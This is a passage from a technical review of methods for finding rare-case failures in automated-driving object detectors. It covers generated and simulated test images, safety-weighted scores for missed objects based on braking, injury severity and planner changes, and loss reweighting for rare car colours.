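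Metzen and colleagues checked that naming the attributes in the prompt produces the rare groups. They defined 100 groups of cars from five colours, five backgrounds and four body types. They then generated 40,000 images with specific prompts and another 40,000 with the prompt "An image of a car", and sorted both sets into the groups with CLIP, a model that compares images with text. With specific prompts, every group made up at least 0.5% of the images, where an equal share would be 1%. With the general prompt, the distribution had a long tail, and the rarest group made up less than 0.01%.

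To see whether the method would find a known fault, they also built a classifier from CLIP that labels an image "car" or "truck" according to which text it matches better. To plant a fault for red SUVs in forests, for example, they added a third score, equal to the lowest of the image's similarities to "red car", "car with forest background" and "SUV". This score is high only if the image matches all three descriptions, and it counts towards "truck". They planted 20 such faults, one at a time, and recorded where PromptAttack ranked the faulty group among the 100.

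With 16 or more images per group, the ranking was close to optimal. Fewer images made the scores too noisy. The choice of generator mattered more than picture quality. The method still worked with crude images made in five steps, but did much worse with two newer versions of Stable Diffusion, which sometimes applied the car's colour to the background. The planted faults were easy to find in one respect, because the researchers defined them with the same attributes that the method searches.

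In the minivan experiment, PromptAttack searched for errors in five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the orange minivan in the snowy forest, VGG16 labelled 25 percent of the images "snowplow", and ViT-B/16 did so for 300 of 1,000. Changing only the colour, size or background in the neutral prompt did not mislead ViT-B/16. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the error occurs because snowplows are more often orange than minivans are and appear more often in snow, and because a rear view hides the plough. A pairwise search could easily have missed this group. Other classifiers had other weaknesses. ResNet50, for example, labelled some large green minivans "police van".

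To see whether the error occurs outside generated images, the researchers selected 16 real photographs matching the snowplow prompt from LAION-5B, a collection of web images. Each classifier labelled between six and eight of them "snowplow", so the error also occurs in real photographs. But the generated images did not reliably show how often it occurs. ConvNeXt-B mislabelled only 1 percent of the generated minivans but six of the 16 real ones. With so few photographs, the 95 percent interval for the real-image error rate is wide, from about 15 to 65 percent, but all of it is well above 1 percent.

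These are misclassifications, which matter less for braking than missed objects do. A search for dangerous failures therefore has to score missing boxes, as BEV2EGO does.

### Working outwards from one failure

*Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) shows how to start from a known failure and find its cause, whereas PromptAttack starts without one. Scenic is a programming language for describing traffic scenes. A short program fixes some features of a scene and gives the others a random distribution. For example, it can place a car 20 to 40 metres ahead, facing within 5 degrees of the road's direction. Software draws scenes from the program and rejects impossible ones, such as those with overlapping cars. A simulator renders the rest as images, with exact labels for every car.

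For their case study, the researchers rendered scenes in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with 13 car models, 14 kinds of weather and car colours distributed as in real-world statistics. Unusual colours are therefore as rare in the images as on the road unless the engineer overrides the default. The researchers trained the SqueezeDet detector on 4,000 images with one to four cars each. It reached 83.1 percent precision and 92.6 percent recall on general test images. On images of rainy nights, precision fell to 72.8 percent, while recall was almost unchanged at 92.8 percent.

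They then picked one test image in which the detector had drawn three boxes, two of them false, around a single car seen from behind at a slight angle. Recall was therefore 100 percent and precision 33.3 percent. They wrote nine scenarios that each kept some features of this image and varied others, and tested the detector on 150 images from each:

| What the scenario varied | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
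|---|---|---|
| 1. Car model and colour | 80.3 | 100 |
| 2. Background | 50.5 | 99.3 |
| 3. Position and orientation, slightly | 62.8 | 100 |
| 4. Position, but staying close to the camera | 53.1 | 99.3 |
| 5. Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9 | 98.6 |
| 6. Position and angle | 67.5 | 100 |
| 7. Background, car model and colour | 61.3 | 100 |
| 8. Position, staying close with the same apparent angle | 52.4 | 100 |
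| 9. Position and car model, staying close | 58.6 | 100 |

If precision stays low when a feature varies, the failure doesn't depend on that feature. With a different background, the detector still drew about one false box for every correct one. With a different car model and colour, precision rose to 80.3 percent, close to its usual level, so something about the original car contributed to the failure. Varying the angle as well as the position raised precision from 58.9 to 67.5 percent, while keeping the car close to the camera lowered it from 58.9 to 52.4 percent. Fremont and colleagues concluded that car model, closeness and viewing angle all contributed to the failure, and that the model mattered little once the car was close.

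The effect of closeness could be due to chance, because with 150 cars and a precision near 55 percent, the standard error of a difference between two scenarios is about 4 points. The role of colour also remains unclear, because scenarios 1 and 7 changed it together with the car model. Adding one scenario that varies only the paint and another that varies only the model would separate the two effects.

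The researchers next replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images and retrained the detector, keeping the size of the training set constant. They tested each version on 400 general images:

| Replacement images | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing image | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| Scenes with a close car | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| Scenes with a close car at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 |

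Training on copies of the failing image made the detector worse, presumably because it overfitted to a single scene. Training on varied scenes with a close car raised precision by 4.5 points. Recall fell by 1.1 points, which is about one standard error for a test with roughly 1,000 cars. The varied scenes reduced false boxes, as intended, but this is no evidence that the same procedure would reduce misses.

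A second experiment gives little evidence of that either. Fremont and colleagues replaced 5 percent of another training set with scenes in which one car partly hides another. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on such scenes rose from 62.8 to 68.9 percent and recall from 65.7 to 67.3 percent. Results on the original test images barely changed. The gain in recall is smaller than the variation between runs.

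### Is the detector at fault or the picture?

The main objection to all of these methods is that a detector may fail on a generated image because the image is wrong. A generated pink sports car, for example, may be misshapen or not pink. Such errors are most likely for rare classes, because image generators also learn from collections in which those classes are scarce. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes several studies with unrealistic output and suggests that a likely cause in one of them was a shortage of training images of rare conditions.

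Rendered images show the car with the right shape, but *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) cautions that the CARLA simulator produces simpler textures, more uniform materials and a narrower range of objects than real scenes have.

Generating several images of each combination makes the result less dependent on accidents in single images, but a large search will still flag some groups by chance. Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of cars in every one of 1,230 groups, with 16 images per group. About nine groups will have four or more misses by chance alone, and these could be mistaken for systematic errors. Testing each suspect group on 16 fresh images, generated with new seeds, eliminates nearly all of these false alarms, since a group without a real problem has a 0.7 percent chance of reaching four misses again. New seeds cannot expose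 a fault that the generator repeats, such as deformed wheels on every pink sports car, because the failure will recur with every seed.

Human reviewers can catch faults in generated images, such as deformed wheels. Orrú and colleagues had two people check every vehicle image they generated for training and kept only those that both accepted. The reviewers accepted 67.7 percent of the 19,144 images made from text prompts, but only 42.9 percent of the 14,040 photographs that Gemini 2.0 Flash had recoloured. Beige often came out closer to white, silver, grey or brown. An engineer who tests a detector on recoloured cars without checking the images may therefore be testing the wrong colours.

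Rejection rates vary widely with the generator, the edit and the reviewers' criteria. *SparseWAM* (2026) used the newer FLUX.2 model to edit driving images by removing the car ahead, inserting a pedestrian, or changing the scene to night or rain. Reviewers rejected only 1.82 percent of the edits. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) provides a useful checklist, discarding images with invented vehicles, altered silhouettes, incomplete rendering or merged objects.

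Automatic checks take less human effort. The one in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) wrongly accepted 3 percent of the images and wrongly discarded 18 percent of the valid ones, judged against human assessors. However, the choice of checker can bias a search for misses. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) uses a detector to verify edits of real frames before comparing six driving models on them, which is reasonable when the models under test are separate from the checker. If an engineer verified pink cars with a detector similar to the one under test, the check would discard the cars that both detectors miss, and the search would not find those failures.

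Real images provide the most direct evidence, but studies tend to use few. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compares simulated failures with two real drives, at 10 and 25 mph, in which a person partly hid a stop sign. The real drives showed similar instability. They support the claim that such failures occur, but two drives are too few to support the paper's conclusion that the simulation accurately reflects real robustness.

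### Generated objects in real street scenes

Some newer methods keep part of a real photograph. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) kept the pixels of a real car and generated new surroundings, adjusting the generator's starting noise to make a detector fail. They report failures in 6.58 percent of the images, which would be five of the 76 car images they compared with the original. In one example, the detector still failed after they changed the white car to red and to blue, so the failure did not depend on white paint. Because the method searches for failures, the percentage does not indicate how often they occur on the road.

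*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) did the reverse and documented the comparison with real objects much more fully. The researchers started with 179 street photographs from the LostAndFound dataset, each with one real obstacle on the road. They used Stable Diffusion to replace the obstacle with an invented object, described by up to four random nouns, 20 times per scene. After they removed failed images by hand, 3,539 remained.

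They tested Faster R-CNN, which recognises a fixed list of classes, and four open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a text prompt describes. The prompt was "object on the street". The table shows the share of objects each detector missed at a confidence threshold of 0.1.

| Detector | Real objects missed | Generated objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 9.5% | 26.4% |
| MDETR | 10.1% | 30.6% |
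| YOLO-World | 25.7% | 49.4% |
| OmDet-Turbo | 29.6% | 26.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3% | 38.3% |

Both columns use the same scenes and nearly the same positions, but the detectors rank differently in each. Faster R-CNN missed three times as many real objects as YOLO-World, yet fewer generated ones. A team counting misses only on the generated images would have chosen the worse detector for the real obstacles. The prompt also had a large effect. With "something on the street", Grounding DINO missed 44 percent of the real objects.

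Mütze and colleagues then made three more generated sets with slightly different settings and ranked the scenes by number of misses. The rankings for the four generated sets correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with one another, but only at 0.44 to 0.61 with the ranking for the real objects. High agreement between repeated runs of a generator is therefore weak evidence that a failure will occur with real objects. The gap may look larger than it is, because each real scene contributes a single hit or miss, which makes the ranking for the real objects noisy.

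Results differed between scenes partly because of where the object stood. The researchers placed random objects at 2,000 positions on the road in selected scenes and found areas where Grounding DINO repeatedly missed them. Such areas also appeared when every object was a robot, so differences between objects did not explain them. Their locations varied with the scene, the prompt and the detector. This suggests that badly drawn objects were not the whole explanation, since they should have made the detectors fail in similar places. A test of car colours therefore needs to use the same positions for every colour, because otherwise a blind spot in the image could be mistaken for a weakness in detecting pink cars.

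This study's miss rates do not transfer to a vehicle's own network, because it tested general-purpose detectors and none of its objects was a car of unusual colour. A team could still use its design, replacing real grey cars with generated grey and pink ones and first checking that the detector misses the generated grey cars about as often as the real ones. If it does, a higher miss rate on the pink cars is much harder to attribute to the generator.

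### Letting a language model propose the attributes

The methods above all depend on someone listing the right attributes. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates that step for detectors. A language model generates hypotheses about conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model then describes objects in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring features in those descriptions into further hypotheses.

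The vision-language model then scores the answers "yes" and "no" to each hypothesis for each object, including objects the detector missed. The two scores give a match between 0 and 1. If the score is 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the match is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88. The method discards objects with a match of 0.5 or less, sorts the rest by match, and measures within a sliding window how steeply the error rate rises as the match increases. It keeps a hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

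To evaluate the method, Zhang and colleagues ran four detectors on about 12,000 images, including 3,769 from the KITTI driving dataset. Three experts defined 21 kinds of detection error, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the definitions for detection and for a related segmentation task. The method's ten top-ranked results had a precision of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. The slope test will sometimes find a rise by chance, because it takes the steepest of many windows, some with as few as five objects. The researchers also offer a stricter version based on rank correlation and a significance test.

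GH-ESD works on existing images, so it cannot confirm a fault on pink sports cars if the recordings contain none. Its hypotheses could still supply the attributes for a covering array, and generated images could provide the combinations missing from the recordings.

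## Scoring a missed object by its consequences

Recall gives the same weight to missing a car in the ego vehicle's lane as to missing one parked 80 metres away, so researchers have proposed scores that weight each miss by its possible consequences. Some scores are based on how hard the vehicle would have to brake, some also include the likely injuries, and others depend on whether the miss changes the planned path.

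The weights have to separate detectors that have the same recall but whose misses differ in consequence. In an invented example, a test set contains 1,000 labelled car boxes, recorded at ten frames a second from an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s. Detector A misses ten different parked cars in one frame each, all 80 metres ahead and 10 metres to the side of the vehicle's path. Detector B misses one stopped car in the ego vehicle's lane for ten consecutive frames, as the distance shrinks from 35 to 21.5 metres, and first detects it at 20 metres. Each detector misses ten boxes, so both have a recall of 99 percent.

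### Time to collision and required braking

Time to collision is the distance R to an object divided by the closing speed Δv. For the car that detector B misses, it falls from 2.3 to 1.4 seconds. The same time to collision is more serious at a higher closing speed, because stopping within R requires a deceleration of Δv²/(2R), which equals Δv divided by twice the time to collision. With two seconds left, a vehicle must brake at 1.25 m/s² if it is closing at 5 m/s and at 7.5 m/s² if it is closing at 30 m/s.

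Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, therefore score the braking itself. Their Maximum Deceleration Rate applies to missed objects. For each frame with a miss, they calculate the constant deceleration that would just avoid a collision after a reaction time t of 0.3 seconds. If the object's speed is constant, this is

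a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)).

The score is the highest value over all frames in which the detector misses the object, capped at 10 m/s². Kaul and colleagues call values below 2 m/s² safe, 2 to 4 moderate, 4 to 6 critical and anything higher imminent. For the two detectors, the formula gives:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Highest required deceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 6.6 m/s² |
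| Cars with a critical or imminent miss | 0 | 1 |
| Sum over all missed cars | 14.9 m/s² | 6.6 m/s² |

Detector B looks more dangerous in the second and third rows, but detector A looks more dangerous by the sum, because ten harmless misses add up to more than one serious miss. Kaul and colleagues prefer the sum for comparing detectors because the mean hardly varies between them. An assessor who uses the sum should also count the misses above a fixed severity.

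The score also does not depend on how long a miss lasts. If detector B had missed the car only in the frame at 21.5 metres, its score would still be 6.6 m/s², although a tracker would easily have filled in that frame. The score can also be too low for a long miss. In one recording from the Argoverse 2 dataset, a detector failed to match a car in the ego vehicle's lane for about 16 seconds, yet the required deceleration peaked at only 2.4 m/s² because the recorded vehicle slowed down and stopped behind the car, reducing the closing speed to zero. A vehicle that relied on this detector would probably have kept going. An assessor can allow for this by holding the ego vehicle's speed constant from the start of the miss and recalculating the distance frame by frame.

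A companion score, False Speed Reduction, covers objects the detector reports but that don't exist. It multiplies the time a false object persists by the average braking it calls for. In a nuScenes recording, one false object lasted 39 frames, or 19.5 seconds. It never required more than 1.6 m/s² of braking, but its score reached 7.2 m/s, equivalent to an unnecessary slowdown of 26 km/h. Lowering the confidence threshold to recover missed pink cars also admits more false objects, and the two scores express both effects in physical units.

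Kaul and colleagues applied the scores to three perception pipelines on nuScenes. The table shows their results for cars. They group errors by object, so a car missed in several frames counts once. In the table, a miss is critical at 4 m/s² or more, and a false object at 2.5 m/s or more.

| Pipeline | Recall | Missed cars | Critical misses | False objects | Total False Speed Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
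| AB3DMOT | 0.70 | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint | 0.67 | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion | 0.60 | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s |

The deceleration score changes how the pipelines rank on false objects, because CenterPoint produces more of them than AB3DMOT but they cause less braking in total. The ranking on misses is the same as the ranking by recall, since between 21 and 24 percent of misses are critical in every pipeline. The score is therefore more useful here for choosing which misses to examine than for choosing a pipeline. Even the ranking by recall is provisional, because all three pipelines used the same confidence threshold of 0.1, which suits some detectors better than others.

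Most of the "critical" misses are also less serious than the label suggests. Before scoring a miss, Kaul and colleagues check whether a collision is possible within five seconds. They draw an ellipse around the positions each vehicle could reach, with a half-width of 0.9 + t² metres after t seconds, or 25.9 metres after five seconds. Because both vehicles get one, even if one is parked, the check can count a car 50 metres to the side as a possible collision. In about 90 percent of the critical misses of cars, the missed car was off the ego vehicle's path. A stricter check that follows one predicted path per vehicle reduced the number of critical and imminent misses across all pipelines from 2,946 to 47, but it can overlook a collision that depends on a later manoeuvre. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for screening failures, not for certifying a system.

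### Adding the severity of a collision

Required braking is the same for a missed cyclist and a missed lorry at the same distance and speed. Composite scores also account for who would be hurt.

In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) describe a score between 0 and 1 that they first presented in 2020. For a detector without tracking, the score starts as the average of two ordinary measures: 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses and false detections) to real objects, and the average overlap of the matched boxes. Closer objects need more accurate boxes. The score then falls if the detector is slow to find an object within the safe following distance, or misses it altogether. For the worst miss in a frame, the score is multiplied by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if there is a risk of minor injuries,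 0.5 if there is a risk of serious ones and 0 if a death is likely. In one street scene from KITTI, a detector with perfect precision found five of nine objects but missed a cyclist in the vehicle's path, and its score for the frame was 0.

Volk and colleagues compared three detectors on KITTI and on a simulated motorway:

| Detector | KITTI: mean average precision | KITTI: safety score | Motorway: mean average precision | Motorway: safety score |
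|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Of the two detectors with the lowest average precision on KITTI, Faster R-CNN has the higher precision but the lower safety score. The safety scores differ by only 0.02, and the paper gives no margin of error. On the motorway, ranking by safety score moves RRC from last place to first. Volk and colleagues attribute this to RRC finding the most collision-relevant cars, even though it found the fewest cars overall. Another possible reason is that half of the starting value comes from the overlap of matched boxes, which does not fall when a detector misses cars. The published figures don't separate the two explanations. All three motorway scores are in the range that the paper labels "insufficient", so the ranking is no reason to prefer a detector with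 a recall of 4 percent.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, simplify the object part of this score and combine it with a score for lane detection. Each object gets a criticality c between 0 and 1, calculated from the time to collision and from how closely and how soon the two paths approach each other. A missed object also gets a severity I, estimated from accident statistics, and the product w = c·I. The score for a frame is

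S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …),

where the object with the largest w comes first. Suppose a frame contains ten cars. The detector misses one with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.6, and finds nine with a criticality of 0.1 each. The score is 1 − 9.6/17.2 = 0.44. Without the factors of 16 and 4 it would be 0.68, and recall in the frame is 90 percent.

In one of the paper's simulated scenes, the detector misses a car approaching from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The simulation uses a statistical sensor model instead of real detectors, so the result shows how the formula behaves but not which detectors are safer.

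The formula can lower the score considerably for a harmless miss when nothing in the frame is critical. If all ten cars are equally remote and the detector misses one with a severity of 0.6, the score is 0.66 whether each car's criticality is 0.1 or 0.001, because the criticality cancels out.

Severity also involves a judgement about acceptable harm. For pedestrians, Gamerdinger and colleagues use a published model in which the probability of serious injury is eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), with

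z = −2.9893 + 0.0013V² + 0.0286A

for an impact speed V in km/h and a pedestrian aged A. For a 40-year-old at 50 km/h, the probability is 0.80, which the paper converts to a severity of 0.64. At 30 km/h, it is 0.34. The paper treats any probability below 0.5 as no harm to the pedestrian, so a one-in-three chance of serious injury counts as a safe outcome or slight damage to the car. An assessor should check such thresholds before relying on the resulting number.

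A miss also gets little or no weight if the criticality measure does not rate the situation as dangerous. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) tested several measures on simulated accident scenes. Time to collision flagged only 3 percent of the pedestrians labelled as critical, and a measure based on safe following distances flagged 28 percent. Time to collision is calculated as if a pedestrian standing at the kerb will stay there. The researchers' own measure, which allows for a sudden change of direction, flagged 45 percent. They generated the labels from similar assumptions about where a pedestrian could go, which probably favours their measure, but the result is still a good reason not to weight missed pedestrians by time to collision alone.

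### Measuring whether the plan changes

A planner-based score replaces these rules with the planner, the software that makes the driving decision. Philion, Kar and Fidler introduced the best-known one, the planner KL-divergence, in 2020. The planner assigns probabilities to the ego vehicle's possible future positions twice, first using the true list of objects and then using the detector's list. The score is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all positions, where p is a position's probability under the true list and q is its probability under the detector's list. It is 0 if the detector's errors don't change the probabilities and rises as the two sets diverge.

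Suppose the planner can only stop, slow down or continue. Given the true objects, it assigns these options probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If the detector misses the stopped car and the probabilities become 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, the score is 2.48. If it misses only a distant parked car and they become 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02, the score is 0.0006.

Philion and colleagues also inserted false objects at points on a grid to map where the planner was sensitive to them. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses hypothetical objects while the vehicle is driving to decide which parts of the camera image to examine more closely. A detector first processes a small, low-resolution copy of the image. The method then adds an imaginary vehicle at one position after another and records where it would change the planner's action. A high-resolution detector examines those areas and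 the detections that the current action depends on. The process repeats until it requests no new areas.

Their main planner is a simple braking controller. It checks a corridor extending 1.2 metres to each side and up to 80 metres ahead, and calculates the deceleration needed to stop before any object there. Below 1 m/s² it keeps its speed, from 1 m/s² it slows down, and from 3.5 m/s² it brakes hard. Detector A's ten cars are outside the corridor, so missing them does not affect its braking. Detector B's car should make the controller slow down at 35 metres and brake hard by 30 metres, so missing it changes the action in all ten frames, unless another object in the corridor already requires the same braking.

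A safety score has a weakness if it counts a missed object only when removing that object changes the car's action. If a truck and a pink car are standing side by side and either would justify hard braking, removing the pink car from the list of objects leaves the action unchanged, so missing it scores zero. In part of their evaluation, Pham and colleagues avoid this by counting every object that would require braking on its own.

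They tested the method in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, on 155 routes with three variations of traffic each, which makes 465 runs. A route follower steered, and the braking controller acted on what each perception pipeline detected. The table shows averages per run, except in the last column:

| Perception pipeline | Pixels processed, relative to the full image | Required braking missed | Unnecessary hard braking | Runs with a preventable collision |
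|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | 4.3% | 0.44 | 4.25 | 7 |
| Medium resolution | 10.2% | 0.35 | 3.90 | 8 |
| High resolution | 38.4% | 0.33 | 3.97 | 5 |
| Full resolution | 103.1% | 0.32 | 4.77 | 6 |
| Probing the planner | 8.1% | 0.28 | 3.07 | 2 |

The reduction in unnecessary hard braking is statistically significant against every other pipeline. There were too few collisions to support strong conclusions about collision rates. The 95 percent interval is about 0.05 to 1.5 percent for 2 collisions in 465 runs, and about 0.35 to 2.5 percent for 5. Only the difference in collision rate from the medium-resolution pipeline was significant. Even a controller that received the true positions had one preventable collision. The experiment supports probing as a way to find the positions that matter to a planner, but it did not test unusual cars.

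### Dependence on one planner

A score based on one planner may not hold for another, since a miss that leaves one planner's action unchanged may alter another's. Pham and colleagues found evidence of this when they took image areas selected for a controller that looks straight ahead and used them with one that follows the curve of the road. The share of braking that was justified was 14 to 22 percentage points lower than with areas selected for the curved path. The drop was 10 to 21 points with a controller that warns by time to collision.

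Physical scores depend on a planner too. The Maximum Deceleration Rate assumes a vehicle that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes in a straight line, which is a simple planner not meant for deployment. A score based on the vehicle's own software is at least specific to the vehicle under assessment. When that software changes, the team can recalculate the score from stored object lists without driving again. The team does not need the planner's code. Pham and colleagues probed PDM-Closed, a published planner, using only its inputs and outputs, and in 97.2 percent of scenes it chose a path within half a metre of the one it chose with high-resolution detections. However, the planner must accept a list of objects, which many end-to-end models do not.

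This reply is sound only if the planner responds properly to what it receives. Alpamayo-1.5, the end-to-end model that Cercola and colleagues tested, often failed to brake for obstacles that were evident in its own image representation. A planner with the same fault would drive much the same whether or not the detector found the obstacle, so the planner-based score would rate a dangerous miss as harmless. Reporting a physical score as well exposes such cases, because if a missed object requires 7 m/s² of braking but missing it has no effect on the plan, that points to a fault in the planner.

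### Reporting by class and by encounter

None of these weights depends on how rare an object is, so a weighted average can hide failures on a rare class as easily as plain recall can. Counting only the cars that require braking does not help if pink cars are as rare among them as on the road in general. The published results would not reveal such failures. Kaul and colleagues report cars and trucks separately, and Pham and colleagues separate vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, but neither paper divides cars by colour or body type.

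Averages over frames also hide failures, because most frames require no reaction. On nuScenes, the probing method led to the same action as the high-resolution detector in 98.7 percent of frames. Pham and colleagues also counted results by braking episode, an unbroken run of frames in which the annotated objects required braking. With the probing method, the controller never braked in about a third of these episodes, and with the high-resolution detector it did only slightly better. These figures come from a single camera and a general-purpose detector, so they don't represent a production vehicle.

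An assessor can count an encounter from when an object that requires a reaction becomes visible until the ego vehicle has stopped behind it or passed it, so ten frames of the same pink car count as one encounter. For each encounter, the assessor records the longest run of consecutive frames in which the object was missed and the deceleration still needed when the tracker confirms the object. Pham and colleagues count an encounter as a success if the vehicle braked at some point, which would include braking that came too late.

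With invented figures, a report might look like this, where "late" means that the vehicle needed more than 6 m/s² once the tracker had confirmed the car:

| Group | Encounters | Late | Share late | Median longest run of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common colours | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 2 frames |
| Rare colours | 12 | 3 | 25% | 14 frames |
| All cars | 2,012 | 7 | 0.35% | 2 frames |

The bottom row would pass most reviews, but the row for rare colours would not. That row contains only 12 encounters, however, so the 95 percent interval for the share of late detections runs from about 5 to 57 percent. Even if none of the 12 had been late, the true share could still be as high as 22 percent. The runs of 14 frames also suggest that the network fails on these cars persistently, whereas isolated misses would suggest chance. Before using such weights or groups in training, the team should stage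 or simulate more encounters with the rare colours, with grey cars in the same positions for comparison.

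## Changing the training data, the sampling and the loss

A team whose network too often misses cars of a rare colour can collect more of these cars for training, show the network the existing ones more often, or give each one a larger weight. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average loss:

average loss = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w_Nℓ_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N),

where ℓᵢ measures the network's error on example i and wᵢ is that example's weight. A common choice of loss is −ln c, where c is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. If c is 0.98, the loss is 0.02, and if c is 0.5, the loss is about 0.70.

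Each training example normally has a weight of 1 in the loss. If the aim is to reduce expected harm, an example's weight should depend on the consequences of an error. Hitting a stopped pink car is as dangerous as hitting a white one in the same place, so by this reasoning both should get the same weight. The number of examples already reflects how often each colour occurs, so there would have to be another reason to give pink cars extra weight.

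### When rarity justifies extra weight

One possible reason is that the network learns more from a rare example than from a common one. Suppose a group's miss rate m is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples from that group. One more example then lowers m by about m/(2n). If the group makes up a share p of all cars, the overall miss rate falls by about p·m/(2n). In a representative training set of N cars, n = pN, so the reduction is about m/(2N).

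The share p cancels out, so under this assumption the value of a new example depends on how often the network misses the group, not on how rare the group is. If the network misses 10 percent of pink cars and 1 percent of the others, a new pink car is worth ten new cars of other colours. If it misses both equally often, a new pink car is worth no more than a new grey one. Boreiko and colleagues found no general penalty for rare colours, so a team should measure the miss rate before it collects extra examples. The argument applies only to new examples, because doubling the weight of a pink car already in the training set adds no information about other pink cars.

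A team may also want a minimum recall for every class. Suppose one colour makes up 1 percent of cars, and the network's recall is 90 percent for that colour and 99.5 percent for all other cars. The team requires at least 95 percent for each colour. Retraining raises recall for the rare colour to 95 percent but lowers it for the others to 99.4 percent. Among 100,000 cars, the network then finds 50 more of the rare colour and misses 99 more of the others, so expected harm has probably increased. The team might still accept this, because people in cars of the rare colour would otherwise bear a much higher risk than everyone else, or because the vehicle may later operate in a town where all the taxis have that colour. The team should state these judgements about fairness and uncertainty when it chooses the weight.

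Weights can also correct for classes that are rarer or more common in the training set than on the road. If one car in 3,000 is pink in the training set but one in 1,500 is pink on the road, giving pink cars a weight of 2 restores the right proportion. Yellow vehicles make up 5.5 percent of BDD100K but 2.8 percent of KITTI, so a team that trained on BDD100K for use around Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded, would roughly halve their weight.

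Liu and Feng explain that rare classes make the gradient noisy even in a representative dataset. A team can reduce the noise by drawing pink cars ten times as often and multiplying their loss by one tenth, which leaves the average gradient the same. This changes how efficiently the network learns without changing the training objective.

### How much a rare group already counts

Rare cars can have a large influence on training even with equal weights if the network does badly on them. Suppose they make up 1 percent of the data and have an average loss of 0.70, while common cars have an average loss of 0.02. The rare cars contribute 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.0070 to the overall average loss and the common cars 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198, so the rare cars account for 26 percent of the total.

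If the team gives the two groups equal total weight, each rare car counts as much as 99 common ones. The rare cars then contribute 0.35 to the loss and the common cars 0.01, so 97 percent of the loss comes from 1 percent of the data, and training does little to preserve accuracy on the rest.

Once the network has improved and the loss on rare cars has fallen to 0.10, they supply 5 percent of the total loss without weighting, but still 83 percent with equal group weights. Pink cars, at the British rate of one in 1,490, supply only 2.3 percent of the unweighted loss even when the loss on them is 0.70. A moderate weight is easier to justify for such a small group than for one that already supplies a quarter of the loss.

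### Resampling and reweighting

Several standard methods give more influence to rare or difficult examples:

| Method | Rule | Needs group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-factor oversampling | Show a frame max(1, √(t/f)) times as often | Yes |
| Class-balanced loss | Multiply the loss by (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ) | Yes |
| Focal loss | Multiply the loss by (1 − c)^γ | No |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Minimise the largest average loss of any group | Yes |
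| Weighting by appearance cluster | Multiply the loss by (η + (1 − s)^γ)/(η + 1) | No |

Repeat-factor oversampling shows frames containing a rare class √(t/f) times as often in training, where f is the share of frames that contain the class and t is a threshold chosen by the engineer. If pink cars appear in one frame in 1,000 and t is 0.1, those frames are shown √100 = 10 times as often, along with every grey car, tree and building in them. *GA-EIRFS* (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the repeat factor according to how well the lidar captured each object, using the number of laser points, the variety of surface directions and the share of the surface covered. In one experiment with the CenterPoint detector, mean average precision rose from 0.552 to 0.563 and average precision for bicycles from 0.306 to 0.359. The mean also rose in three other experiments. The adjustment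 addresses sparse lidar data, so it would not by itself favour an unusual visible colour.

Class-balanced loss, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2019, limits the extra weight given to rare classes. It assumes that each new example of a class partly overlaps with earlier ones, so n examples count as only (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β) distinct ones. With β = 0.999, 67 pink cars count as about 65 distinct examples and 100,000 ordinary cars as about 1,000. Each pink car then gets about 15 times the weight of an ordinary car, compared with about 1,490 times under inverse-frequency weighting.

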